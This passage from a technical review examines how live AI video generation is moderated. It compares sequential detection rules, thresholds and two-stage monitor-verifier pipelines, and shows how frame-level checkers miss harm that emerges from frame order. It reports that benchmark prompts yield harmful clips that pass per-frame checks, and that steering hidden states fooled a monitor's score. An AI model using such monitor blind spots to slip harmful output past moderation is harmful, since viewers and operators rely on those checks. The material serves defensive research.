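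The guarantee behind these figures is weaker on real video than it seems. It requires the expected score of the next harmless frame to stay at or below $\mu$ whatever the earlier frames looked like, although the scores don't have to be independent. If a classifier gives a harmless beach scene 0.3 on every frame, the condition fails as soon as the scene begins, and the rule stops the stream within a second. To prevent this, the operator would have to raise $\mu$ above the average score of the highest-scoring harmless scene, which would make the rule slower to detect borderline harm or unable to detect it at all.

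*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes the need to specify in advance which distributions belong before the change and which after. The method may be too general for moderation, because a harmless cut from a quiet room to a crowded beach is also a change.

An operator that cares mainly about the interruption rate can avoid these assumptions by calibrating on whole harmless streams. The procedure is the same as for the maximum rule, except that the operator records each stream's highest running total or average instead of its highest score.

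The threshold must then stay fixed during the stream. In *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) compared a fixed threshold with one recalculated for each point in the video, using a detector that distinguishes AI-generated video from real video. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%. On a dataset that differed from their calibration data, the fixed threshold on the maximum score gave 6.8%, and the recalculated threshold gave 19.1%. Each recalculated threshold met the target at its own point, but the false alarms at different points added up.

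### What the maximum costs

The same study shows how much the choice of rule can affect accuracy. Cakiroglu and colleagues scored about 27,000 clips in pieces of 16 frames, using motion data already stored in the compressed video files. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random generated clip above a random real one, where 0.5 is chance. Taking the maximum over a whole clip gave 0.641, using only the last piece gave 0.850, and averaging all pieces gave 0.885. The first piece alone gave 0.80, so taking the maximum over more of the video made detection less accurate.

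Much of that decline came from the dataset, because the real clips were longer than the generated ones and had more chances to produce a high score by accident. When the researchers matched the lengths on another set, the maximum gave 0.68 at every point in the video. Averaging also suits their task unusually well, because a generated clip is generated from beginning to end. A harmful clip may be harmful for only half a second, which would barely change an average over a minute.

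### Six rules on a streaming generator

Cao and colleagues compared six rules on generated streams. Their small model computes one score per chunk from the generator's internal state, so the rules had only seven scores to combine for each five-second stream. The researchers again tuned the settings on half of the streams and tested them on the other half.

Besides the cumulative sum, Shiryaev–Roberts and exponential weighting, they tested three other rules: a memoryless rule that uses only the newest score, the maximum over a recent window, and a running total of positive evidence. They tried each rule both as the sole trigger for stopping the stream and as a trigger for calling the verifier, a compute-intensive model that then decides whether to stop it.

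| Rule | No verifier, 7 chunks | No verifier, 21 chunks | With verifier, 7 chunks | With verifier, 21 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiryaev–Roberts | 5.93 | 10.81 | 2.51 | 10.39 |
| Window maximum | 5.99 | 10.81 | 2.32 | 8.54 |
| Cumulative sum | 6.09 | 11.32 | 2.43 | 10.01 |
| Exponential weighting | 6.15 | 10.19 | 2.67 | 9.40 |
| Positive evidence | 6.43 | 12.40 | 2.43 | 9.32 |
| Memoryless | 6.61 | 10.81 | 2.35 | 8.78 |

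The figures are harmful frames shown per unsafe stream. For the seven-chunk streams without a verifier, each rule could interrupt up to 5% of harmless streams. The differences between the six rules were small, and their confidence intervals all overlapped. The window maximum first crosses a threshold when the newest score does, so without a verifier it should stop every stream at the same chunk as the memoryless rule with that threshold. The gap between 6.61 and 5.99 therefore probably comes from the choice of thresholds, and it is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst rules.

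Memory clearly made a difference only when interruptions had to be rare. With a 1% limit and no verifier, the cumulative sum let through 11.61 harmful frames per stream (95% interval 9.55 to 13.84), compared with 18.82 (16.04 to 21.78) for the memoryless rule. Cao and colleagues explain that a 1% limit requires a threshold so high that only an extreme chunk can push a harmless stream over it. Several moderately suspicious chunks in a row are rarer in harmless streams, so a rule that adds them up can trigger on weaker evidence.

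That result depends on very few harmless streams. Each half of the data contained about 112 of them, so a 1% limit allowed about one interruption, and one unusual stream could have determined the memoryless rule's threshold. The intervals describe variation among streams and may not include the uncertainty in that threshold.

Accumulating scores gained nothing when there was a verifier. A false alarm then triggers one call to the verifier instead of an interruption, so the operator can set the threshold low enough for the first harmful chunk to cross it. On the short streams, exponential weighting was worse than the memoryless rule by 0.32 frames (0.09 to 0.62), and the intervals for the other four differences included zero. Cao and colleagues also refitted the scores to match the observed probability of harm more closely. The three rules they retested stayed in the same order, so badly scaled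 scores don't explain why the cumulative sum failed to help.

Their explanation is that harm in these streams arrives at once and then usually lasts until the end. If the first harmful chunk already has a high score, a rule gains nothing by waiting for the next one. Persistence helps the cumulative sum under a 1% limit, because lasting harm keeps adding to the total even when no single chunk is above the threshold.

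### Streams that build up or come and go

This explanation would not cover a scene that becomes violent gradually. A cumulative sum might stop such a scene earlier than a memoryless rule, which would act only once a single chunk was bad enough. The explanation also wouldn't cover content that stays borderline throughout, such as a long sexualised scene without nudity. Whether a moderator should stop that scene is partly a policy question. A running sum counts enough borderline material as a violation, and some services may not agree.

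Cao and colleagues tested few streams of this kind. They wrote 97 requests for scenes that drift from an ordinary opening into something unspecified, but only 9.3% of the resulting streams contained harmful video, and the six-rule comparison doesn't include them.

Changing the instruction partway through a stream is another possible exception. The internal score rose by an average of 2.44 after an unsafe change, compared with 0.14 after a harmless one, but the rise after an unsafe change was often too small to trigger the verifier. The picture changed before the internal state did, because the generator's memory still contained the harmless opening. A rule that added up several moderate increases might help, but the study reports results only for the memoryless rule on these streams.

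A running sum can miss short, repeated glimpses of harmful content. With the settings in the worked example, a frame that scores 0.9 adds 0.45 to the sum, and two harmless frames that score 0.2 each are enough to cancel that. One-frame glimpses a second apart would therefore never add up, however many there were. A moderator could catch them by counting separate bursts over a minute or more, but it would need a maximum rule to react to each glimpse.

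If a count of flagged frames never declines, false flags can eventually stop a harmless video. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built a monitor that stops a chatbot's answer once it has flagged a set number of tokens, the pieces of text a language model produces. Raising that number lowers the risk of a false stop but increases the risk of missing harm. An answer ends after a few hundred words, but a video stream can run indefinitely. At 24 frames per second, a classifier that wrongly flags one frame in 10,000 would reach a count of three after about 21 minutes on average. A video moderator would therefore have to let old flags expire.

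### Learning how to combine scores

An operator can also train a model to decide how much each frame should count. Attention, a common method, calculates a weighted average:

$$A_t = \frac{\sum_{i \le t} e^{q_i} v_i}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{q_i}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the evidence of harm in frame $i$, and $q_i$ is the importance the model gives it. If every $q_i$ is equal, the result is an ordinary mean. If one is much larger than the rest, the result is close to that frame's $v_i$. The score also takes little compute to update live. The monitor in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* keeps running totals for the top and bottom of the fraction and updates them with each new token.

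Learned rules can perform poorly on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues trained monitors on short prompts and tested them on long ones. Attention-based monitors raised too many false alarms on the long prompts, and averages of all kinds diluted harmful passages that made up a small part of the text. Their alternative takes the highest value of each of several learned measures of harm and adds them up. They also used the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, extending a rule from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). That rule is a compromise between a mean and a maximum, since it limits the influence of an isolated error without diluting a short harmful passage across a long text.

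A moderator trained on five-second streams and used on hour-long ones could face the same problem. Training on long inputs isn't an easy solution, because Kramár and colleagues found that it cost more than ten times as much for similar results. *ReactVAU* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness in models that follow live video. These models save space by compressing their memory of earlier frames, which dilutes brief, rare events. *ReactVAU* adds a separate memory that protects suspicious material from compression.

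Training data for video usually has a label for the whole clip and none for individual frames. Multiple-instance learning is designed for this situation, and *Learning Where and When* (2026) calls it the dominant method for finding unusual events in video from such labels. It treats a video as a bag of short segments. A bag is positive if at least one segment is, as *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025) explains. *Weakly-Supervised Spatiotemporal Anomaly Detection* (2026) trains its model so that

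$$\max_{i \in B^+} s_i \ >\ \max_{i \in B^-} s_i$$

where $B^+$ is a video that contains an unusual event and $B^-$ is a normal one. The model learns to give at least one segment of the positive video a higher score than any segment of the normal one.

This builds the maximum rule into the classifier. According to the survey, the simplest form of the method often concentrates on the most obvious segment and may miss subtle ones. In live moderation, the most obvious segment may come well after the onset. The maximum rule also suits borderline content poorly, since a video can be unacceptable as a whole even if no single segment is. Some later versions let neighbouring segments influence each score, but a live moderator can use only the segments that have already arrived.

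### Acting before the event is over

Research on early event detection addresses the delay. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) defines the task as recognising an event after it begins and before it ends. It notes that detectors trained only on complete events tend to need the whole event to recognise it, and that early predictions can be overconfident. Some systems wait for enough evidence. *Enabling Early Audio Event Detection with Neural Networks* (2017), for example, adds up non-negative confidence scores and reports a sound once the total reaches a threshold.

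Li and colleagues trained their text monitor on labels for individual words as well as whole answers so that it could classify unfinished answers. It had an F1 score above 0.95, about the same as a check of the full text, using an average of 18% of the tokens.

A monitor can also stop too early. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares a new text monitor with two older ones, including Li and colleagues' design, on 300 answers in which people had marked the harmful words. The older monitors tended to stop before any harmful words appeared, perhaps because they reacted to keywords. The paper is promoting its own monitor, but its finding suggests that some of the speed Li and colleagues report could come from stopping too early.

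Measures of speed can hide this and other kinds of error. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) measures how far through a conversation an alarm comes, averaged over the conversations that trigger one. A monitor could improve that figure by reacting only to the easiest cases, so the paper also reports how many failures each monitor catches. Exposure doesn't have that weakness, because a missed stream adds all its harmful frames to the total. But exposure is zero whether a moderator stops a stream when the harm begins or ten seconds earlier. The interruption rate doesn't record the early stop either, because it counts only harmless streams. An operator comparing rules would have to measure separately how much harmless video each one cuts off before the harm begins.

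## Harm that no single frame shows

If each frame of a stream looks harmless by itself, all the frame scores are low, and combining them by adding or averaging won't reveal the harm. A moderator needs a model that examines several frames together, and for some kinds of harm the model must also take the order of the frames into account.

### Three kinds of harm

Some harm, such as nudity or a severe wound, is visible in a single frame. A moderator needs only one such frame and a classifier that recognises the harm to catch it.

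Other harm can be recognized only from several frames, but their order doesn't matter. In their paper on *VSG-Safe*, a moderation system from Wuhan University, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues describe a threat filmed in close-ups. One frame shows a person holding a knife, and another shows a second person in a defensive posture. Neither frame alone shows who is threatening whom, but a viewer who sees both, in either order, can work it out.

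Order-dependent harm disappears when the same frames appear in a different order. *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a set of prompts for testing the safety of video generators, gives the example of a billboard that shows one half of a swear word and then the other. Showing the halves in the opposite order removes the word. A video of someone stepping over a railing, played in reverse, shows them climbing back to safety. Dangerous flashing also depends on the order of frames.

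A live moderator can still prevent order-dependent harm after part of the sequence has played. If a swear word is split across two chunks, the first half is harmless until the second appears, so the moderator only has to hold back the chunk that completes the word. But it needs a record of the earlier chunk to recognize that the new one completes the word.

Miao and colleagues use the term "temporal risk" for videos whose frames look harmless individually but not in sequence. These include actions that unfold in stages, objects that turn into something offensive, and innocent elements, such as subtitles, that become harmful when linked over time. This definition doesn't require the order to matter, so the knife scene would qualify too. In some examples, it is hard to say whether the harm depends on order. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which presents a moderation model for text, images, video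 and audio, criticises frame-by-frame checks for missing a step-by-step tutorial on assembling a dangerous device. If someone shuffled the tutorial's frames, a viewer could still tell what was being built, but not how to build it.

### Why pooled frame scores ignore order

Cao, Guo and colleagues prove that a large class of moderators can't detect order-dependent harm. Let $V = [f_1, \dots, f_T]$ be a clip of $T$ frames, and let $V_\pi$ be the same frames in a shuffled order $\pi$. The proof for the maximum rule takes four steps:

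1. A frame-level classifier's score $s(f)$ depends only on the image $f$, so a frame keeps its score when it moves to another position.
2. $V$ and $V_\pi$ therefore have the same scores in a different order.
3. The largest of a group of numbers doesn't depend on the order in which they are listed, so
$$\max_t s(f_t) = \max_t s(f_{\pi(t)})$$
4. Both clips have the same maximum, so they fall on the same side of any threshold and receive the same verdict.

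For example, a clip with frame scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 has a maximum of 0.3 in any order. Its mean is always 0.2, and the number of frames above any threshold never changes either. The same argument covers every method of the form

$$g(V) = \Phi\big(\psi(f_1) \oplus \psi(f_2) \oplus \dots \oplus \psi(f_T)\big)$$

Here $\psi$ turns each frame into a number or a list of numbers, $\oplus$ combines the results in a way that ignores order, and $\Phi$ is any further calculation. Shuffling the frames leaves the input to $\Phi$ unchanged, so the output can't change.

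Suppose a clip is harmful, but the same frames in shuffled order are harmless. A moderator that ignores frame order gives both versions the same score, so at any threshold it either passes both and misses the harm or blocks both and raises a false alarm.

The proof doesn't cover exponential weighting or the cumulative sum, because their results can depend on the order of the scores. But both rules use only the scores, so neither will flag a video in which every frame looks plainly harmless, whatever order the frames come in.

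The proof also assumes that the moderator scores every frame. If it scored only every twelfth frame, a shuffle might move a harmful frame into a scored position and change the verdict. The verdict would change because the moderator had scored different images, and it would still not use their order.

The proof also does not rule out detecting harm that depends on several frames, regardless of their order. If $\psi$ records a raised knife in one frame and a frightened person in another, the combined description can contain both, and $\Phi$ can learn that they are dangerous together. Taking the maximum of per-frame harm scores discards that information.

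Finally, many video models label each frame with its position, so their output can depend on the order of the frames. The proof doesn't apply to these models, but they still might not use the order.

### What a shuffle test can show

A shuffle test checks whether a model uses frame order by comparing its output for a clip with its output for a randomly reordered copy. Cao, Guo and colleagues applied the test to X-CLIP, a model that scores how well a video matches a text description. They used 168 real clips of actions with a lot of movement and shuffled each one eight times. The average score was 0.2429 for the original clips and 0.2430 for the shuffled ones. The AUC for telling a clip from its shuffle was 0.499, which is chance. The small change in scores was statistically significant, so X-CLIP does respond to frame order, but the change is too small to be useful.

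A model can understand what happened in a video and still score the same when the frames are shuffled. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) points out that objects can reveal the order of events. For example, an intact glass must come before a broken one, wherever the two frames appear. A model's accuracy can also improve without the model making more use of frame order. After the training that the paper tested, a model with 8 billion parameters improved from 37.1% to 41.9% on 105 questions, but it scored 42.9% when the frames were shuffled.

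A drop in the score after shuffling can also be misleading. Shuffling destroys smooth movement, so a model might score the clip lower only because it looks unlike any real video. Playing the clip backwards is a better control because it keeps neighbouring frames together and changes only the direction of events.

### Generated clips that pass on every frame

The proof doesn't establish whether video generators produce this kind of harm. To find out, Cao, Guo and colleagues submitted 123 prompts from T2VSafetyBench, unchanged, to LTX-Video, an open generator. Of these, 52 describe harmful actions that unfold in stages and 71 describe innocent elements that become harmful when linked. They generated four clips of about four seconds each from every prompt, and the video language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged each clip from eight frames in order.

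Of the 208 clips of staged actions, 26 passed a frame checker that scored eight frames per clip, although the video language model classified them as harmful. Twenty of those still passed when the checker scored all 97 frames. The researchers also tested three other wordings of the same requests. Across all four wordings, 107 clips that the model classified as harmful passed the eight-frame check. Of these, 35 contained an unsafe frame that the check had missed, and the other 72 passed on every frame.

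These counts depend on how well one checker, Q16, detects harm in an image, and on its threshold, which is uncertain. A different image classifier might have flagged a video that Q16 passed on every frame.

The unmodified prompts about linked elements produced no clip that both passed the checker and was judged harmful by the model. This may reflect the generator's limits more than the level of risk. Miao and colleagues found that weaker generators can seem safer because they fail to depict abstract or complicated harm, and they expected the danger to grow as generators improved. LTX-Video dates from 2024, so newer generators could produce more of these clips. The result for staged actions, however, isn't specific to LTX-Video. Four other open generators, each given 40 prompts and making one clip per prompt, produced harmful clips that passed the eight-frame check for 29% to 46% of the prompts.

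### How people judged the same frames

A video language model had labelled all these clips, so Cao, Guo and colleagues checked its labels with 110 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks. They used 61 clips that the model had labelled harmful but the eight-frame check had passed, and 64 harmless clips. Each participant saw the clips in only one of five forms and rated them from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a rating above 50 as a decision to block.

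| What people saw | Clips the model judged harmful: blocked | Harmless clips: blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Video in its original order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight stills in order | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| Single frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

None of the 61 clips came from the unmodified prompts, because the researchers hadn't saved those videos. So the study shows how people interpret such clips, but not how often ordinary requests produce them.

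The reversed videos provide the best evidence that order matters. They contain the same frames as the originals and move smoothly, yet people blocked them far less often. Shuffling the frames also changed verdicts. The majority verdict differed between the original and shuffled versions of 37 clips, and in 35 of those cases people blocked the original and passed the shuffled version.

The result for stills matters most for designing a moderator. Eight ordered stills kept about 84% of the difference in block rates between the two groups of clips. The stills were about half a second apart, so most of the harm was recognisable without smooth movement. If this holds for other material, a live moderator could use a short sequence of recent stills, sampled twice per second, instead of processing every frame. The study didn't include shuffled stills, so it can't separate the effect of their order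 from the effect of seeing eight moments side by side.

The comparison with single frames is weaker than it looks because of how the researchers worded the question. For staged actions, they asked how strongly the material showed "an unsafe action/theme that emerges only from the SEQUENCE of frames". A rater who takes this literally has to rate any single image low. The wording doesn't explain the low ratings for shuffled and reversed videos, because those are also sequences.

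Still, the single frames seem harmless. When a clip passed Q16 on every frame, people blocked its single frames 5.4% of the time, about as often as frames from harmless clips. When a clip contained an unsafe frame that the checker missed, the rate was 13.7%.

The same wording problem affects the test in which Qwen2.5-VL saw one frame at a time and flagged only 24.1% of the clips that had passed Q16 on every frame. The researchers asked it whether each image by itself showed something that emerges only from a sequence. The low figure is therefore poor evidence that a good image model, asked a normal question, would miss these clips.

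### A detector that uses order

Cao, Guo and colleagues also used the video language model as a detector. It distinguished the harmful clips from shuffled versions of the same clips with an AUC of 0.74. The AUC for a frame checker is 0.50, and the proof shows that it can't be higher. People's ratings reached an AUC of 0.84.

The researchers acknowledge that the 0.74 is partly circular, because the model that selected the clips also scored them. Clips chosen for their high scores in the original order are likely to score lower when shuffled, even if the model's scores are partly noise. The result for people doesn't have this problem, since their ratings weren't used to select the clips.

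A moderator also has a different task, which is to tell harmful clips from harmless ones, and no real user watches shuffled video. The researchers didn't measure a false-alarm rate for the detector. In the user study, the model flagged none of the 64 harmless clips, but that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5.6%. Those clips also came from plainly harmless prompts, and a clip of someone leaning on a railing to enjoy the view would be a harder test.

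The model was much worse than people at recognising that a different order can make a clip harmless. It classified 54% of the shuffled clips as harmful, while most people did so for only 11%. It seems to respond partly to the presence of a person, a railing and a drop, not just to what the person does. In live moderation, this could cause false alarms when a harmless scene contains the same elements as a dangerous one.

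Two of the researchers, Yuxin Cao and Wei Song, also worked on the later streaming study. Both papers use harm categories from T2VSafetyBench and rely on a video language model for labels, so their agreement that moderators should judge clips as a whole doesn't amount to independent confirmation. The streaming study contains a result that points the other way. Cao and colleagues trained the small model that scores the generator's internal state to give a harmful chunk a higher score than a shuffled copy of it, by adding this term to the training objective:

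$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{shuf}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ m - g(z) + g(\pi z))\big]$$

Here $g(z)$ is the score of a harmful chunk, $g(\pi z)$ is the score of its shuffled copy, and $m$ is the required margin. The penalty is zero once the original outscores its shuffled copy by at least $m$. The training made the model more sensitive to order but didn't reliably reduce exposure, and a model of the same size that ignored order did just as well. Each chunk covers only three steps of the generator's compressed video, so the result doesn't show whether order would help over several seconds.

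### How a clip-level classifier reads a sequence

Clip-level classifiers use order in different ways. A space-time network applies small filters that cover several neighbouring frames at once. For one pixel, the simplest version is

$$y_t = w_{-1}x_{t-1} + w_0x_t + w_1x_{t+1}$$

where $x_t$ is the pixel's brightness in frame $t$ and the weights $w$ are learned. With weights of −1, 0 and 1, brightness values of 10, 20 and 30 give 20, and the same values in reverse give −20. The filter therefore distinguishes a pixel that is getting brighter from one that is getting darker. Real networks learn many such filters, which also cover neighbouring pixels, and later layers combine their outputs into longer movements. Other networks divide the clip into small blocks, label each with its place and time, and learn which blocks to compare.

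Video language models usually convert each sampled frame into tokens with an image model. They place the tokens in order, add the moderation policy as text and use a language model to generate a verdict. An operator can therefore change the policy without retraining. But much of their training involves questions that a model can answer without using the order of the frames.

*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) compares the two approaches on clips of faces. Shuffling the frames greatly reduced the performance of two vision-only networks but made little difference to the video language models. Qwen3-VL improved slightly on one dataset, from 0.5511 to 0.5538.

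Video language models can follow the order of events, but they may instead fill it in from what usually happens. In *What Happens When*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked three commercial models to list the events in instructional videos. On one set of videos, GPT-4o put every event in the right order 40.8% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time after the researchers rearranged the events. In one video, someone arranges stones for a campfire, lights it and is left with ashes. GPT-4o gave the same order when the ashes came first. The models did much better on videos that joined unrelated events, which have no usual order. GPT-4o correctly ordered four such events 80% of the time, compared with 85% for people. With eight events, it managed 51.7%, while people managed 80%.

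These models are now old, but more recent ones also depend only partly on frame order, according to *Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark of questions about brief events. Shuffling the frames lowered the accuracy of three models by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points, though accuracy was low with or without shuffling. Qwen 3.6-27B, for example, answered 27.3% of the questions correctly with the frames in order. On a smaller set of questions, removing the frames that showed the key event lowered accuracy by 7.7 to 15 points. For these questions, having the right frames mattered more than having them in the right order.

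Training can make a model rely more on frame order. *ORDO* (2026) trains video language models on examples whose answers depend on that order. On a test of movement, shuffling or reversing the frames lowered the original models' scores by about 9 points and the retrained models' scores by 24 to 30. *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge via Self-Generated Comparisons* (2026) reports a similar change in models that judge whether a description of events is true. After training, shuffling the frames lowered their AUC on questions about order towards chance, and reversing the frames lowered it below chance. A model that uses order should behave this way, because reversing a video makes a true statement about its order false. Neither paper trained a moderator, but training on similar examples could help one distinguish climbing over a railing from climbing back.

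### SafeWatch and the choice of frames

A model can use the order of frames only if it receives enough of them. *SafeWatch* describes a video language model built for moderation whose design can easily lose the sequence. A small network divides the video into events, and the model converts one frame from each event into tokens. It processes each section of the safety policy separately so that a rule's position doesn't affect its weight. For each rule, it keeps only the most relevant image tokens, and it could discard up to 90% of them with less than a 1% loss in performance. It outputs a description of the video, a verdict on each of six kinds of harm, and an explanation.

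This works well on the researchers' own benchmark, where SafeWatch's accuracy on generated videos averaged 72.0% across the six categories, compared with 44.8% for GPT-4o. But SafeWatch receives only one frame per event, so it can compare different events in order but can't follow the movement within one. If stepping over a railing counts as one event, SafeWatch receives a single still of it. The researchers found that one frame per event best balanced accuracy and efficiency, which suggests that few videos in their benchmark depend on such movement.

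The benchmark's labels are also uncertain. Several AI models labeled each video by exchanging responses until their answers matched, and people checked only a sample. Nahin and colleagues found several wrong labels when they reviewed a random selection. Their system, SafeLens, takes at most one frame per second, so it too would receive no more than one or two frames of a quick action.

SafeWatch takes an average of 3.9 seconds per video, including the time to write the explanation. That would be too slow to check every chunk before release. A live version could save time by giving only a verdict, but it would need a different way to choose frames, because it can't divide a video into events that haven't happened yet.

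### Carrying people and objects forward

VSG-Safe keeps a record of the scene and updates it with each frame. The record is a scene graph, a list of the people and objects in the video and the relations between them. Zhang and colleagues write it as

$$G_t = \{(v_i, c_i, a_i)\},\ \{(v_i, r_{ij}, v_j)\}$$

Each person or object has an identity $v_i$, a category $c_i$ such as "person" or "gun", and attributes $a_i$ such as "bloody". The relation $r_{ij}$ connects two of them, as in "person holds gun". VSG-Safe builds the graph for frame $t$ by updating or adding to the graph for the previous frame.

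To build the graph, one network outlines the people and objects in each frame and matches them to those it has already found, so a person who leaves and returns keeps the same identity. A small vision-language model describes their attributes. Another network predicts relations between people and objects from how each changes over time, including pairs that never appear in the same frame. A final network processes attributes and relations separately, weights the two results and labels the video safe or unsafe. In the knife scene, the graph can connect the person holding the knife to the person it points at, even though no frame shows both.

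Zhang and colleagues divide videos into three shot types. In a camera shot, one frame shows everything that matters. In a continuous take, the meaning becomes clear over neighbouring frames. In a discontinuous take, unrelated material separates the relevant frames. The types describe where the evidence is, not whether its order matters. The knife scene and the swear word on the billboard could each be either kind of take.

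VSG-Safe may not detect all harm that depends on the order of events. The network that predicts relations receives the position of each frame, so it can in principle distinguish an approach from a retreat. But the finished graph doesn't record when each relation held, so the final network may be unable to recognize harm that depends on which of two relations came first. Zhang and colleagues report no shuffle test that would settle this.

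### VSG-Safe's results and false alarms

Zhang and colleagues compared VSG-Safe with seven other moderators on generated videos that they had collected and labelled themselves. The set has 340 videos, half of them harmful, averaging 150 frames each. The researchers give no false-alarm rates, but these can be calculated from their accuracy, recall and F1 scores. The table shows the share of harmful videos that each moderator caught, followed by the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flagged.

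| Moderator | Camera shots | Continuous takes | Discontinuous takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 (single frames) | 84% / 0% | 21% / 13% | 28% / 17% |
| MHSC (single frames) | 87% / 0% | 5% / 2% | 8% / 3% |
| Tencent CI (commercial service) | 81% / 0% | 26% / 20% | 24% / 31% |
| UGCG-Guard (vision-language model) | 99% / 59% | 93% / 74% | 89% / 77% |
| Qwen-VL (video language model) | 97% / 0% | 83% / 18% | 65% / 23% |
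| VSG-Safe | 100% / 0% | 97% / 1.6% | 94% / 3.8% |

The other two, NSFWJS and ViViT, specialise in sexual content and violence respectively, and both did poorly on this mixture of harms.

The frame-level classifiers caught most of the harm visible in a single frame but little of the harm that appears only across frames. Qwen-VL caught much more of both kinds but also flagged about a fifth of the harmless videos. UGCG-Guard caught nearly all the harm, but only because it flagged most videos, including most of the harmless ones.

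The gap between VSG-Safe and the rest is probably smaller in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained VSG-Safe for this task but used the other moderators as released. The scores for Q16, MHSC and UGCG-Guard also imply a different mix of harmful and harmless videos from the one used for VSG-Safe, so the tests don't seem to have been identical. Each of VSG-Safe's false-alarm rates is probably based on one or two videos. On an older set of short, blurry generated clips, VSG-Safe's accuracy was 77.2% and Qwen-VL's was 60.4%. On real footage of violence, the two were almost equal, at 97.4% and 96.8%.

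In another test, removing relations from the graph lowered accuracy by 35.9 points, while removing attributes lowered it by 16.9. This shows that it helps to know who is doing what to whom, which is different from knowing the order of events.

### Could VSG-Safe run live?

VSG-Safe takes 0.124 seconds per frame, so it can process about eight frames per second. A stream at 24 frames per second would produce frames three times as fast. Even the slower generator in the streaming study, at 16 frames per second, would be too fast for it. A 12-frame chunk from that generator lasts 0.75 seconds, but VSG-Safe would take about 1.5 seconds to process it. After a minute of video, it would be almost a minute behind. Q16 needs only 0.008 seconds per frame.

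Scoring four frames per second would take about half a second of computing for each second of video, so VSG-Safe could keep up. The results for eight stills suggest that rate might preserve enough of the sequence. But people and objects move further between widely spaced frames, which could make them harder to match from one frame to the next, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

Speed is one obstacle to using VSG-Safe on live streams. Another is that it uses every frame of the video, including later ones, to decide which people and objects might be related. A live version would have to work with past frames and repeat the calculation as new ones arrived. The graph would also keep growing during a long stream unless the system removed old entries, and removing them too early could break the link between a knife and its target. With a false-alarm rate of 1.6% on videos of a few seconds,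 the system would also wrongly interrupt a large share of hour-long streams. VSG-Safe therefore isn't ready to moderate a live stream as published, and the paper lists real-time detection as future work.

The graph might be more useful for live moderation than the full system. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen-VL a text version of the graph from earlier frames along with the next part of the video, which raised its accuracy on 42 videos from 42.9% to 95.2%. They had picked videos on which unaided models did badly, so the typical improvement would be smaller. A live moderator could still work this way, since a short text record takes far less space than the earlier frames and can pass from one chunk to the next.

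## Using a cheap check to decide when to run an expensive one

A slow verifier model can still moderate a live stream if a lightweight check screens every chunk and sends the verifier only the suspicious ones. Engineers have long used this arrangement to choose which images or messages need a closer look. Cao and colleagues use it to choose chunks within a single stream, where the lightweight check's mistakes matter more because the viewer sees every chunk it clears.

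### From hidden state to verdict

The first stage uses the generator's hidden state, the numbers its network computes while producing a chunk. The generator computes them anyway, so copying them takes no measurable time. The system handles each chunk as follows:

1. The generator removes noise from the chunk in four passes. On the last pass, the system copies the hidden state from the tenth of the network's 30 blocks of layers.
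2. It condenses the copy into three lists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of the chunk's three steps of compressed video.
3. A small network with 2.37 million parameters turns the lists into a score $s_t$.
4. If the score is below a threshold $h$, the decoder produces the frames and the viewer sees them immediately.
5. If the score reaches the threshold, the system decodes the chunk but holds it back while a video language model, the verifier, examines the frames.
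6. If the verifier finds harm, the stream stops and the viewer never sees the chunk. Otherwise the system releases the chunk and the stream continues.

The stream therefore stops at the first chunk for which

$$a_t = \mathbb{1}[s_t \ge h] \cdot V(x_t)$$

equals 1. Here $x_t$ is the decoded chunk, and $V(x_t)$ is 1 if the verifier finds harm and 0 if it doesn't. The system has to run the verifier only when the first term is 1.

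A simple classifier distinguished harmful chunks from harmless ones better using the hidden state (AUC 0.860) than using the finished latent (0.748). The small network reached 0.897, which is high enough for ranking chunks but too low to be the only basis for stopping a stream.

The score can fall sharply even when the video improves only slightly. In a failed experiment, Cao and colleagues responded to each alarm by pushing the hidden state away from the direction associated with harm and generating the chunk again. Over 359 such attempts, the average score fell from 9.26 to −5.21, but exposure fell only from 46.25 frames to 40.74. The intervention changed the numbers that the small network relies on but left most of the harm in place.

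### Why the first threshold can be low

When a verifier checks the chunks that the small network flags, a harmless chunk stops the stream only if both models misclassify it. The operator can therefore set a low threshold for the small network and accept more false alarms from it.

In one test, Cao and colleagues lowered the threshold until 13.3% of held-out harmless streams crossed it at least once. The verifier cleared every flagged chunk, so the system stopped none of those streams. In the main comparison, the two-stage system stopped one of 225 harmless streams, while the verifier stopped four when it examined every chunk. Examining fewer chunks gives the verifier fewer chances to make a mistake, though these counts are too small to establish a difference.

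Viewers may still notice a delay, because the verifier holds each flagged chunk for 322 milliseconds. In the test with the 13.3% crossing rate, the verifier examined an average of 0.37 chunks per harmless stream. Most harmless streams had no delay, but those that crossed the threshold averaged about 2.8 held chunks, or 0.9 seconds of delay in a five-second stream. In the worst case, the system held all seven chunks. A user whose scenes the small network repeatedly misreads would see slower streams even if the verifier cleared every chunk.

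The saving is easy to calculate. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Cerberus*, describe a two-stage system for finding unusual events in surveillance video, and they express its average time per frame as

$$T = T_1 + \rho\, T_2$$

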